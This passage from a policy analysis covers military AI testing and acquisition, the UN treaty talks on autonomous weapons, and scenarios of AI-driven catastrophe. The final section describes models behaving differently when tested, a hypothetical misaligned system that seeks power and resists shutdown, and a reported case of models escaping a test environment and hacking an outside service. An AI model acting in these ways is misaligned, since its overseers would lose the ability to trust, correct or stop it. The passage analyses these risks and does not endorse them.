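The race model assumes that a state gains speed by cutting tests, but some people who want AI in service quickly doubt that it gains much. They think testing that starts early and continues almost without a break is a faster way to get a weapon that troops will actually use, and that a single review of a finished product comes too late to help anyone. They would rebuild review rather than waive it or leave it as it is.

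### Why testing might save time

Faults cost more to fix the later they are found. Wood and Hamilton note that testing a machine-learning system can take longer than its developer needs to build the next version. Suppose the Lapwing's maker releases a new classifier every two weeks and a review takes twelve weeks. By the time the reviewers finish, the version they examined is six releases old. If they find a fault, engineers may have to rework all six later versions. Even if they find none, the army cannot assume the current version is sound, because a small change in training data can alter a model's behavior in ways that are hard to trace.

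Pump Court Chambers' *The lawyer belongs at the design table not the final gate* lists three options when a legal problem surfaces at the end of development: redesign the system, restrict its use or absorb the risk. At the design stage, fixing the same problem might take one line in a requirements document. These barristers sell early legal advice, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but software engineers reached a similar one. Barry Boehm devised a model of repeated development cycles in the 1980s because strictly sequential development worked badly for complex software, according to Goussac and Boulanin (2026) in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*.

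The rework argument applies only if somebody eventually finds the fault. An office that skips review altogether saves the time rework would take, but troops receive a system that still has the fault.

The other argument is about trust. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write that when nobody has established how a model fails, operators learn not to trust it and bypass it. A rushed evaluation would then defeat its own purpose, because operators would not use the system. However, they cite no unit that did this, and in their best example the operators trusted a system too much. In 2003, crews of Patriot air-defense batteries over Iraq relied on a largely automatic mode and shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Operators ignore good systems and obey bad ones because they don't know when the systems fail, so testing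 should reduce both errors. But misplaced trust does not slow adoption, so the argument is stronger as a reason to test for safety than as a reason to expect faster adoption.

### Advisers inside the firms

Wood and Hamilton want militaries to place legal and operational advisers in defense companies. The advisers would advise companies on request, without adding a layer of oversight. They would help engineers prepare for the weapons review, the senior review and the trials together, although Wood and Hamilton think the time pressure is worst in the senior review.

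An operational adviser at the Lapwing's maker might warn in the first month that crews hide launchers under netting, so the training images should include netting too. A legal adviser might explain what reviewers will want to know about how the weapon tells a launcher from a crane truck, and engineers could record that information during trials they were already running. When the formal reviews began, officials would have a file compiled throughout the weapon's development.

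Australian researchers proposed something similar in *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022), which would start the Article 36 review in early design and have the armed forces and industry discuss the weapon throughout. Companies already produce some of the evidence such a review needs. Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* describes a February 2026 test in which Anduril's YFQ-44A, an uncrewed fighter aircraft, switched in flight between two companies' autonomy software and completed the same mission points under both. Lawyers can use records of such tests as evidence that a system is predictable, but they would need different records to judge whether it can tell a military target from a civilian one.

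An adviser who spends a year among a firm's engineers may come to share their hopes for the product, or may want a job there. *Slowing the Pentagon’s Revolving Door* (2026) cites a 2021 count by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, of 1,700 senior officials who took arms industry jobs within five years of retiring from government. The count does not measure how often such moves affect officials' judgment. Advisers of this kind would have no approval authority, which limits the damage, but a hurried review panel might rely heavily on their advice. Rotating them between firms and barring them from later jobs there would help.

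A company that can choose what to disclose could ask about easy questions and keep quiet about its classifier's worst failures. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, calls independent assessment of companies' claims a long-standing core requirement for military and safety-critical systems. Discretion is still useful because engineers speak more freely to someone who cannot delay their program. The requirement to disclose therefore has to come from elsewhere, most obviously the contract.

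Goussac and Boulanin argue that militaries should write explicit, testable requirements before they ask for bids, specify in the contract what the supplier must deliver and prove, and keep their own capacity to test suppliers' claims. They also want governments to publish acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and testing protocols so that companies can design for them from the start. They concede that it is hard to establish how states now carry out their commitments on responsible AI when they speed up purchases, so their proposal rests more on reasoning than on a record of success.

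Continuous review may also never end in a refusal. People who have helped shape a design for a year have reasons to want it approved, and there is no set date on which someone must decide. Wood and Hamilton want review to stop being "a discrete hurdle at the end of development," but that hurdle is what stops a bad weapon. Their plan can answer this objection as long as the advisers only supply evidence and the existing panels still make the decisions, but not if the advice gradually replaces those decisions.

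### Staff, computers and test centers

Kane and Chaudhry think the Pentagon was right to remove old barriers, but they say its Barrier Removal Board "cannot waive its way out of a capacity problem." A waiver can lift a testing requirement, but it can't supply engineers with security clearances, which take most of a year to get, or Pentagon-owned computing facilities, which take six to eighteen months to accredit and sometimes longer. It also can't give the department rights to data from its own operations, which many vendor contracts fail to secure.

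They propose that the defense secretary make this capacity a pace-setting project, with the same status as Swarm Forge and one leader who controls a budget. Each month, the under secretary for research and engineering would check how many engineers the project had hired and cleared, how much computing power it had delivered, and how many new contracts secured data rights. If the project had not shifted enough money after two years, the secretary would ask Congress for more.

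Congress would fund independent test centers at universities and federally funded research centers. Their staff would compare a model's target recognition with that of human analysts on classified data, attack the model with hostile inputs, and measure how closely operators check its output at wartime speed. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps has already run the first of these tests. In 2024 it found that Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Kane and Chaudhry know of no newer public figure.

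Proponents of review that keeps pace with development would relax security accreditation but never capability evaluation. Security accreditation establishes whether software endangers the network that hosts it, and one authorization can take twelve to eighteen months. For models that change every few months, proponents would grant provisional accreditation and monitor the software continuously. Capability evaluation establishes whether the system does what its vendor claims, under which conditions, and how it fails. Proponents argue that a model whose accuracy has not been proved against analysts "has no business in a targeting cell."

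Testers are scarce, and the Pentagon has been losing them. An essay in War on the Rocks (2025) warned that many of the operational test office's most experienced civilians were leaving, and Kane and Chaudhry admit that the office they want to put in charge is depleted. Embedded advisers would have to come from much the same pool. NSPM-11 provides for a reserve corps of outside technical experts. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, the Pentagon's first AI chief suggested that units could have their own qualified AI testers, since software cannot always go back to a central facility "in the heat of war." Both ideas would spread expertise more widely, but neither would produce it quickly, so the scarcity objection holds for the next year or two.

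### Who has to justify an exception

A 2026 comment from George Washington University's law school, *Governance as a “Blocker”*, criticizes the January strategy for turning governance from a baseline into a negotiable exception. Under a baseline, every program has to pass the check, and an official who wants to skip it must explain why. A board whose purpose is to remove barriers shifts the burden of proof to the people who run the check, even if the rule stays the same.

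The comment also objects that the strategy made "model objectivity" a primary purchasing criterion without defining it or giving contracting officers a way to assess it. Meanwhile, retirements, buyouts and layoffs have left the Pentagon with fewer officials who can use this new discretion well. Waivers are riskier when the person granting them doesn't understand what the waived test would have shown.

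The January text is ambiguous about whether testing counts as a blocker, and the comment takes the harsher reading. Supporters of the board could also reply that rules can outlive their purpose if nobody ever has to defend them. Wood and Hamilton accept that some red tape should go, but caution that many rules that look pointless were written after accidents, some of them deadly. This suggests a workable compromise in which officials may remove a rule once they know why it exists.

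### Checks scaled to the stakes

Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, finds the board too reactive, because it deals with obstacles one at a time after they arise. Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, proposes a standing certification board with members from each service, under the chief digital and AI officer. It would sort systems into tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots, document summaries | Automated security scans and performance benchmarks within 72 hours |
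| 2 | Intelligence analysis aids, logistics, predictive maintenance | 15-day review that builds on another service's certification |
| 3 | Autonomous weapons, targeting, combat systems | Full assurance case, with no fixed deadline |

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by test evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough to field in a specific range of conditions. Each service currently sets its own standards for that evidence, so an Air Force certificate has no formal standing with the Navy. Under Courtney's plan, each model would come with a file on its training data, components, licenses and test results, so the next service would not have to start from scratch.

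The Lapwing would fall in Tier 3, so its review would gain little speed directly, but it would benefit if experts stopped spending their time on chatbots. Much depends on who assigns the tiers. An "intelligence analysis aid" can become a targeting tool when a commander starts using its rankings to choose what to strike, and a program office in a hurry has a strong incentive to describe its product as an analysis aid. The tier would have to match the system's actual use and change with it.

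Courtney recognizes that the board could become a bottleneck and proposes a sunset clause that would return certification to the services if the board missed its own published deadlines during its first 18 months. The clause would give the board a strong reason to work quickly, but Courtney proposes no matching penalty for approving a system that later fails. Hegseth's counter-drone guidance has the same imbalance.

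### After each update, and in use

Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes the duty to have lawyers review modified weapons. That duty could slow software that its developer keeps improving. Pump Court Chambers' *The weapon that changes after you field it* warns that every update could become a "hold point," adding delay and cost just when the developer wants to ship.

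Reviewers could avoid a full review of every update by automating the first step. Government testers would keep a set of images that the Lapwing's maker had never seen and run each new classifier on it. An update could go out if its results stayed within agreed limits; otherwise, people would investigate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues more broadly for building this kind of repeated measurement into Pentagon testing. The test results, not the size of the edit, should trigger the deeper review, because small edits can cause large changes in behavior. Deciding how many images are enough is a separate statistical problem.

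Monitoring detects changes that occur after fielding. If an enemy repaints its launchers, or the Lapwing moves from desert to forest, an unmodified classifier will become less accurate. Courtney wants automated alarms for this drift, quarterly joint test reviews for the pace-setting projects and a yearly update of every fielded system's assurance case. A paper covered by Hlad (2026), in *Treat operational feedback as a strategic resource, new paper argues*, likewise treats software as a capability that keeps developing rather than a finished product. Advocates of fielding first would agree with all of this, but they disagree with Courtney about whether feedback from the field can replace evidence that a weapon should have had before fielding.

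### What NSPM-11 supplies

Two experts writing for the Council on Foreign Relations find much of this thinking in Trump's June memorandum. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, reads it as requiring both speed and safeguards, with assurance written into contracts. Michael Horowitz sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits and welcomes the emphasis on commanders' responsibility. Jack Shanahan, who founded Project Maven, also saw no dramatic break, but he told Breaking Defense (*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*) that speed without proper testing is "a catastrophe waiting to happen."

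According to Nguyen, the agencies will build their own means of checking that AI systems meet the memorandum's standard, including independent evaluation and a test range, but the memorandum leaves open who decides what AI may lawfully do. Nguyen wants Congress to write the assurance rules and the revised weapons policy into law and to fund independent evaluation. Horowitz doubts that people will trust this administration to carry out the memorandum's commitments. Kane and Chaudhry are more critical. They object that the memorandum calls for new models within a month but names no office to provide assurance and directs no money to it. Their argument is stronger on the evidence so far, because a duty to test "rigorously" changes little until someone has the staff to do it.

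### What would count as failure

Kane and Chaudhry fear a case in which a model confidently misidentifies a building, an operator trained to move fast approves the strike, and no evaluation record exists to show whether anyone could have foreseen the error. The missing record matters as much as the strike, because without trials investigators could not tell whether a bad decision or chance was to blame, and engineers would not know what to fix. If a Lapwing hit a tractor in conditions that the trials had covered, at an error rate that officials had accepted in writing, investigators could ask whether those officials had set the limit too high.

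By its own logic, this camp must also count slow review as a failure. The rebuilt review has failed if reviewers approve only versions that the maker has already replaced, or if soldiers set aside a certified system and buy their own, even if no one has died from a faulty weapon.

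## The case for legal limits and bans

A government reviewing a weapon is judging something it wants to buy, however quickly it does the review. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organization that promotes the laws of war, therefore wants binding international limits on autonomous weapons. So do Human Rights Watch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres, most of the world's governments and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. In October 2023, Guterres and the ICRC's president jointly called for new law, and Guterres asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots (2023). That year is nearly over, and states have not yet agreed to negotiate one.

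### What better reviews would not fix

Two rules of war depend heavily on judgment. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may target only fighters and military objects, not civilians or soldiers who have surrendered. Under the rule of proportionality, they must not attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Human Rights Watch argued in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity* that machines could not reliably make either judgment. The Lapwing's classifier, for example, can detect that an object looks like a missile launcher, but it does not estimate the military value of destroying the launcher that day or the number of civilians nearby.

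Supporters of autonomous weapons answer that the commander weighs those things before launch. That may be enough for a missile that lands two minutes later, but the Lapwing circles for forty minutes, and people may arrive in the thirtieth. The argument against these weapons supports limits on time and place more clearly than a ban. The part about distinction may also stop applying as image recognition improves.

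Responsibility is a separate problem. A court can try a soldier who deliberately shoots a civilian, but if a Lapwing kills a farmer on a tractor, prosecutors may struggle to find a defendant. The soldier followed the instructions, the commander relied on an approved weapon, and the engineers never chose the target. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and nobody in this case may have had either. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) notes that Human Rights Watch has warned of such accountability gaps. Governments could narrow these gaps without a treaty. A state remains responsible for what its forces do, and a commander who knew that the classifier failed in farmland might still face trial. But proving what the commander knew would require test records, which governments usually keep secret.

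Some people object to autonomous weapons on moral grounds, and would do so even if the weapons were accurate and had a clear chain of responsibility. They believe that only a person should make the decision to kill, because a person can understand what killing means and can decide against it. Egypt argued after a 2023 vote that an algorithm must not have full control over killing, according to the United Nations account of the session. In August 2026, the UN and the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line," according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

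One objection to the moral argument is that an artillery shell does not reflect either, and a gunner may never see the people it kills. Proponents reply that the gunner at least chose to hit that place at that moment, while an autonomous weapon can select its victim from sensor data. The nearest precedent for limiting such weapons is the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which go off when a person steps on them. More than 160 states joined the treaty, but Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all neighbors of Russia, have recently left it.

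Campaigners also doubt that most governments review weapons at all. More than 170 states are bound by Article 36, but on most counts researchers have identified only around twenty with a regular review procedure. Very few publish any results. An established process does not necessarily stop bad weapons either. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, found the phrase "sufficient confidence" six times in the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 and nowhere in the original. Klare thought this suggested that designers who methodically checked off the requirements could count on approval, though this is an inference from the wording rather than from any known decision.

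Even an excellent national review would miss some harms, because they arise only when many countries own a weapon. In a November 2025 resolution, states listed such dangers, including an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of weapons to armed groups, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). A weapons review of the Lapwing would not count any of these dangers against it. This is probably the strongest argument for international rules, since faster or better-staffed reviews would still not cover these dangers.

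### The two-tier proposal

Most supporters of a treaty want to ban only some autonomous weapons. They would prohibit those that by their nature operate without meaningful human control and those that target people, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). They would allow others, with rules that keep each use under meaningful human control.

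Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, would ban weapons that target people "by design or in practice" and systems whose functioning and effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The ICRC took a similar position in 2021 and proposed rules for the remaining weapons. Armed forces would use them only against objects that are military by nature, limit how long, how widely and how often they strike, and keep them away from civilians. A person would supervise each weapon and be able to switch it off in time. In August 2026, the ICRC published a working paper on what a treaty should contain (ICRC, 2026).

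Applied to three weapons, the proposal gives quite different results:

- **The Phalanx gun.** It would remain legal as long as the ship's crew kept supervising it and took care around civilian aircraft.
- **A drone that hunts riflemen.** Imagine a quadcopter that searches a street for anyone carrying a rifle and attacks without confirmation. It would be illegal however accurate it was, because it targets people. Under Directive 3000.09, senior officials could approve the same drone.
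- **The Lapwing.** It hunts a military vehicle, so the ban on targeting people would probably not apply, even though the launcher's crew may die. The difficulty is jamming. Once the link is gone, nobody can call the weapon off. A strict treaty might forbid it, while a looser one might allow it for a few minutes over empty desert.

The Lapwing could also fall under the ban on unpredictable weapons. If its classifier kept learning after launch, its makers could hardly claim to know what it would attack. If the classifier were fixed, whether the ban applied would depend on the results of trials. Governments would therefore still need test and evaluation under a treaty, to determine whether a weapon was banned.

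The phrase "in practice" may prove the most disputed part of Türk's wording. An army could program a drone to attack only motorcycles and then use it where motorcycles always carry people. The drone would be legal without that phrase, because it targets an object, but including the phrase would require lawyers to decide when attacking vehicles becomes attacking their riders.

### From Geneva to New York and back

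States have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The CCW has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. In 2023, Austria and other supporters of new rules also took the matter to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority but whose resolutions are not binding. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes each autumn before the full Assembly does.

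| Year | First Committee: for, against, abstaining | Full Assembly: for, against, abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152 for |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |

The committee figures for 2024 come from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), and the final result for 2025 from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Support rose from 161 to 166 in 2024 because five more states, including Botswana and Grenada, recorded a yes, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. No opponents changed their minds. The committee voted again in October 2026, with 163 states in favor, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

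In the 2023 committee vote, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted no, while China and Israel abstained. In 2024, Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted no. India switched to abstaining, and Ukraine, Poland and the three Baltic states also abstained. The United States neither voted no nor abstained in either year, but in 2025 it voted against a broader resolution on military AI that it had supported in 2024. It objected to a global regime for "centralised control over a critical technology," as quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

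These majorities overstate support for a treaty, because a state can vote for more talks without wanting binding rules. Edwards reported that Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favor of a binding instrument and about a dozen opposed. That is still a large majority, though it excludes countries that hold much of the world's military power.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

In 2025, the First Committee called on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations. On September 5, 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The CCW's Seventh Review Conference then opened in Geneva on November 16 to decide what should follow. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres asked delegates in a video message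 to move toward a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions."

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the fullest account of the week. Løvold favors a treaty and relied partly on what delegates said outside closed meetings. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, but a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a protocol, according to JURIST. About halfway through the conference, 98 states supported or were open to negotiating binding rules (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

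By Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the majority began to make concessions. The proposed "protocol" became an instrument with a "presumption" that it would be a protocol, and then one with "binding and non-binding elements." At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and the prohibitions. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate," and the draft no longer included the words Guterres had asked for.

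The CCW's expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward," which is fair in that the group must now write an instrument. ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate," and Human Rights Watch called the outcome "disappointing," according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

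Reports differ somewhat on who was responsible. A summary of the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) emphasizes Russia's opposition, while CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names the United States and Israel. Under the consensus rule, any one of these states could have blocked a stronger text, and could do so again in 2028.

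### The opponents' case and the replies

The general rules of existing law do not specify how much control a person must keep over an autonomous weapon, or for how long its software may search for a target. Russia argues that existing law already governs these weapons, and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defense interests. The United States prefers voluntary norms. The argument about existing law has force, because the law already forbids armies to attack civilians with any weapon, and a new treaty would not make that more illegal. But states have added specific bans to general law before. In 1995, for example, they adopted a CCW protocol banning blinding lasers, which no army had yet used widely.

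India has called a binding treaty premature, and opponents often add that states cannot ban what they have not defined. The September text weakens that objection, although Løvold calls the report adopted that month heavily watered down. Negotiators also usually settle definitions during treaty talks, not before them. An overly broad definition might still outlaw the Phalanx, while a narrow one might cover only machines that nobody plans to build.

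The argument that autonomous weapons could spare civilians is harder to answer. In a 2018 paper for the CCW talks, the United States listed ways automation could reduce harm, such as more accurate identification of targets and munitions that disable themselves. A robot can also hold its fire when a frightened soldier might not, because nobody dies if the enemy shoots first. The two-tier proposal would preserve much of this benefit, since it allows precise weapons against military objects. But its ban on targeting people could lead to civilian deaths if an army then bombed a building that a drone could have cleared by hunting the riflemen inside.

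Campaigners can reply that a precise weapon may also be used more often, so total civilian deaths could rise even if each strike kills fewer people. Suppose an army makes 100 strikes that kill an average of 0.2 civilians each, or 20 in all. A new weapon halves the rate to 0.1, but it is cheap and risks no pilots, so the army makes 300 strikes and kills 30. Neither side has settled whether armies behave this way. People who hold the strict moral objection would refuse such a weapon even if total deaths fell, and they should admit that refusing it could lead to more deaths.

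The opponents' strongest practical argument is that compliance would be hard to verify, because the forbidden feature may be a few lines of code. One version of the Lapwing requires an operator to confirm each target and another does not, but the two look identical, and an army could switch between them the night after an inspection. Finding software that recognizes people would not prove a violation, since a weapon may need to detect people to avoid them. Inspectors would have to determine what the weapon does after it detects someone, and no military wants to show a rival its targeting code.

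In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, physicists who favor a ban, proposed a partial solution to the problem of verifying that a human approved each strike. An army would store the sensor data and the operator's commands for each strike in a secret file, and give an international body only a short digital fingerprint computed from that file. If another state later alleged that no human had approved the strike, the army could open the file, and the body could recompute the fingerprint to check that nothing had been altered. The method protects secrets and makes it hard to invent a record afterwards, but it cannot reveal a strike that the army never logged, or show whether the operator thought before approving one.

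Supporters of a treaty also point out that states have banned weapons without strong verification. The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspections and has largely held. But armies had less to gain from blinding lasers than they expect from autonomous weapons, which weakens the comparison. A treaty without inspections would do little to stop the major powers from racing to cut testing.

Løvold concludes that serious states must now pursue a treaty outside the CCW, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could then adopt strong rules without Russian or American consent, but those rules would not bind either country. Campaigners hope that stigma would restrain countries that stayed out, and the record on mines partly supports this. The United States never joined the mine ban but hardly used such mines for decades. In November 2024, however, it agreed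 to send them to Ukraine.

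## The warnings of catastrophe and extinction

A treaty that the United States and Russia refuse to join would leave them free to automate their weapons. Some people warn that this could end in catastrophe, meaning harm to very large numbers of people, or in extinction, which here covers both the death of everyone and a permanent loss of human control over the future. Public debate often fails to distinguish the two. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people who speak of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include lesser disasters. A war that killed 99 percent of the world's eight billion people would be the worst event in history, but it would not be literal extinction, because 80 million people would survive.

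Each warning is a chain of claims, and small disagreements about each claim can add up to a large one about the whole warning. If a chain has five claims, and each has a 90 percent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true is 59 percent. At 50 percent per claim, it is 3 percent. The whole chain is never more likely than its least likely claim, so that claim deserves the most attention.

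### A war too fast to stop

Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the first Directive 3000.09, fears a "flash war." The analogy is to the stock market crash of May 6, 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another within fractions of a second. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law puts the losses at about $1 trillion, though the market recovered most of that the same day. Regulators then introduced circuit breakers that halt trading in a stock when its price moves too fast. The 2018 Foreign Policy article that used the phrase "flash war" pointed out that battlefields have no such fail-safe.

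1. Two rivals deploy many autonomous weapons near each other, because each expects to lose to a faster opponent.
2. A malfunction or an ambiguous move leads one side's weapons to fire, and the other side's weapons fire back.
3. The fighting spreads faster than either government can understand or stop it. **(Weakest link)**
4. Leaders who have already lost ships or bases retaliate with larger forces, perhaps nuclear ones.

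A sell order crosses a market in a fraction of a second, but a missile takes much longer to reach its target. Scharre told the podcast 80,000 Hours that an exchange of missiles might take several hours and a ground invasion at least days, because AI will not fundamentally change how fast physical objects move. Leaders would have some time to intervene, though perhaps not enough to work out who started the fighting. Cyberattacks are the exception, since they can take down infrastructure in seconds. Scharre thinks large-scale combat beyond human control may be 30 or 40 years away.

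A military catastrophe could happen without any machine deciding to go to war. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes escalation that emerges from automated systems, incomplete information and people under pressure to respond. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a more extreme scenario, in which governments put many millions of drones in charge of their borders, with "red lines" written into the software. One violation triggers a response that crosses another red line, and the resulting war kills almost everyone. Drones fighting only each other could not kill that many people, so the war would have to spread to cities or to nuclear weapons. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats the danger as most severe where interacting systems are connected to nuclear arsenals.

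### AI in nuclear warning and command

1. A nuclear state uses AI to detect launches, judge an enemy's intentions or recommend a response.
2. The system makes an error that nobody could have found beforehand.
3. Leaders with minutes to decide act on the error, or have already delegated the decision to the system. **(Weakest link)**
4. They launch, and the other side retaliates.

The claim about undetectable errors is strong because nobody has data on what a surprise nuclear attack looks like, whereas engineers can check an image classifier against photographs of real missile launchers. Scharre's example is VRYAN, a Soviet system of the 1980s that was supposed to predict an American attack from signs such as growing stocks in blood banks. The KGB judged its agents partly on how much they reported, so the agents fed the system bogus data. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate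 Military AI Risks* (2026), which draws on war-game experiments, adds that there is no way to verify that an advanced model will not make a catastrophic decision to escalate.

It is more doubtful that leaders would be willing to rely on such a system. The United States, Britain and France have said publicly that people will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle. Scharre would like Russia to make the same commitment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) is less optimistic. It cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suggests that a weaker state that is losing ground might be tempted to do the same. A president who makes the final decision but sees only an AI's summary would also have less control than these commitments suggest.

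Scharre proposes a safer use, training a system to produce arguments that an alarm is false, for example that someone has loaded a training tape or launched a research rocket. Such a system would favor waiting, but its arguments could also persuade leaders not to respond to a real attack.

AI could weaken deterrence even if nobody connected it to launch procedures. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that a state that could locate its opponent's nuclear weapons would find a first strike less risky. Scharre considers a successful first strike very unlikely, because the attacker would need to find almost every submarine and truck-mounted missile at once. But a government that merely fears such a strike may build more weapons or plan to launch sooner.

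### Swarms that replace an army

Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, popularized another warning in *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film about tiny drones that recognize and kill their victims. They argue mainly that a massacre has usually required many armed people, some of whom might refuse to take part, but that a few people could launch a million drones.

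1. Factories learn to make small, armed drones that recognize people, at a low price.
2. A government or an armed group acquires a very large number of them.
3. A few people launch them at everyone who fits a description, such as members of an ethnic group.
4. The drones reach most of their victims before anyone can stop them. **(Weakest link)**

MacAskill and Moorhouse write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a single large aircraft hangar, and that a swarm now costs much less than protection against it. An arsenal that size would be easy to hide, but the drones would still have to reach people. A machine that small has little room for a battery, so somebody would have to carry it close to its target, and a closed window might stop it. Those obstacles matter less if the target is one crowded, undefended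 city.

The proposed ban on weapons that target people addresses this path more directly than any other. It could keep states from mass-producing such drones, but it would not stop a group from building its own.

### Racing past the safety work

In 2023, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and two colleagues listed an "AI race" as one of four main sources of catastrophic risk. The logic resembles the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, but with much greater harm.

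1. Governments come to believe that the country with the best AI will dominate the rest.
2. They press armed forces and companies to move faster, and developers cut safety work.
3. Rivals notice and cut theirs too. **(Weakest link)**
4. Somebody fields a system with a dangerous fault that more work would have exposed.

American officials have supplied evidence for the early steps. According to *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026), Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Hegseth's January strategy ranked slowness as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, and it comes close to ordering the second step.

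The evidence that rivals are responding in kind is weaker. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They therefore advise Washington, which says a race has already begun, to avoid provoking one. But the warning does not depend entirely on a race among equals, because one careless developer in the lead would be enough to cause a catastrophe if the fault were serious enough.

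This chain ends with a faulty system, which could cause a catastrophe only through one of the other paths. War could also start more directly, because a government that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over a program that looks harmless. They think the danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, more likely to turn into war.

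### A misaligned system with access to weapons

Developers train AI partly by rewarding the behavior they want. Because the reward depends on what a system does and reveals little about why, a model can behave well in training for reasons that lead it to behave badly elsewhere. Testing may miss this problem. Rendall and colleagues note that frontier models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes adjust their behavior.

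1. Companies build general-purpose systems that surpass people at planning, persuasion and hacking.
2. One of these systems has goals that its developers did not intend, and their tests fail to reveal it.
3. Armed forces connect it to weapons, or commanders come to depend on its advice.
4. It gathers power and resists shutdown, because both would help it achieve almost any goal. **(Weakest link)**
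5. People try to take back control and fail.

Military access is the least speculative part of these warnings. American forces have already used Claude to help identify targets, and Hegseth has ordered work on AI agents that would help carry out strikes.

AI models have also behaved in ways their makers did not intend. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Klare (2026), in *How AI Could Kill Us All*, cites the incident in arguing that superintelligent AI would have "its own aspirations and preferences." Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, compares the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic to a guided missile that veers off course after launch. Biddle's comparison fits the known facts better, because the models were working on a hacking task engineers had given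 them. The incident does not show a lasting drive for power. But the models still got past limits their makers thought would hold, which would be alarming in a weapon. The researcher Rose Hadshar reviewed the wider evidence on power-seeking AI in 2023 and found no basis for extreme confidence either that it poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

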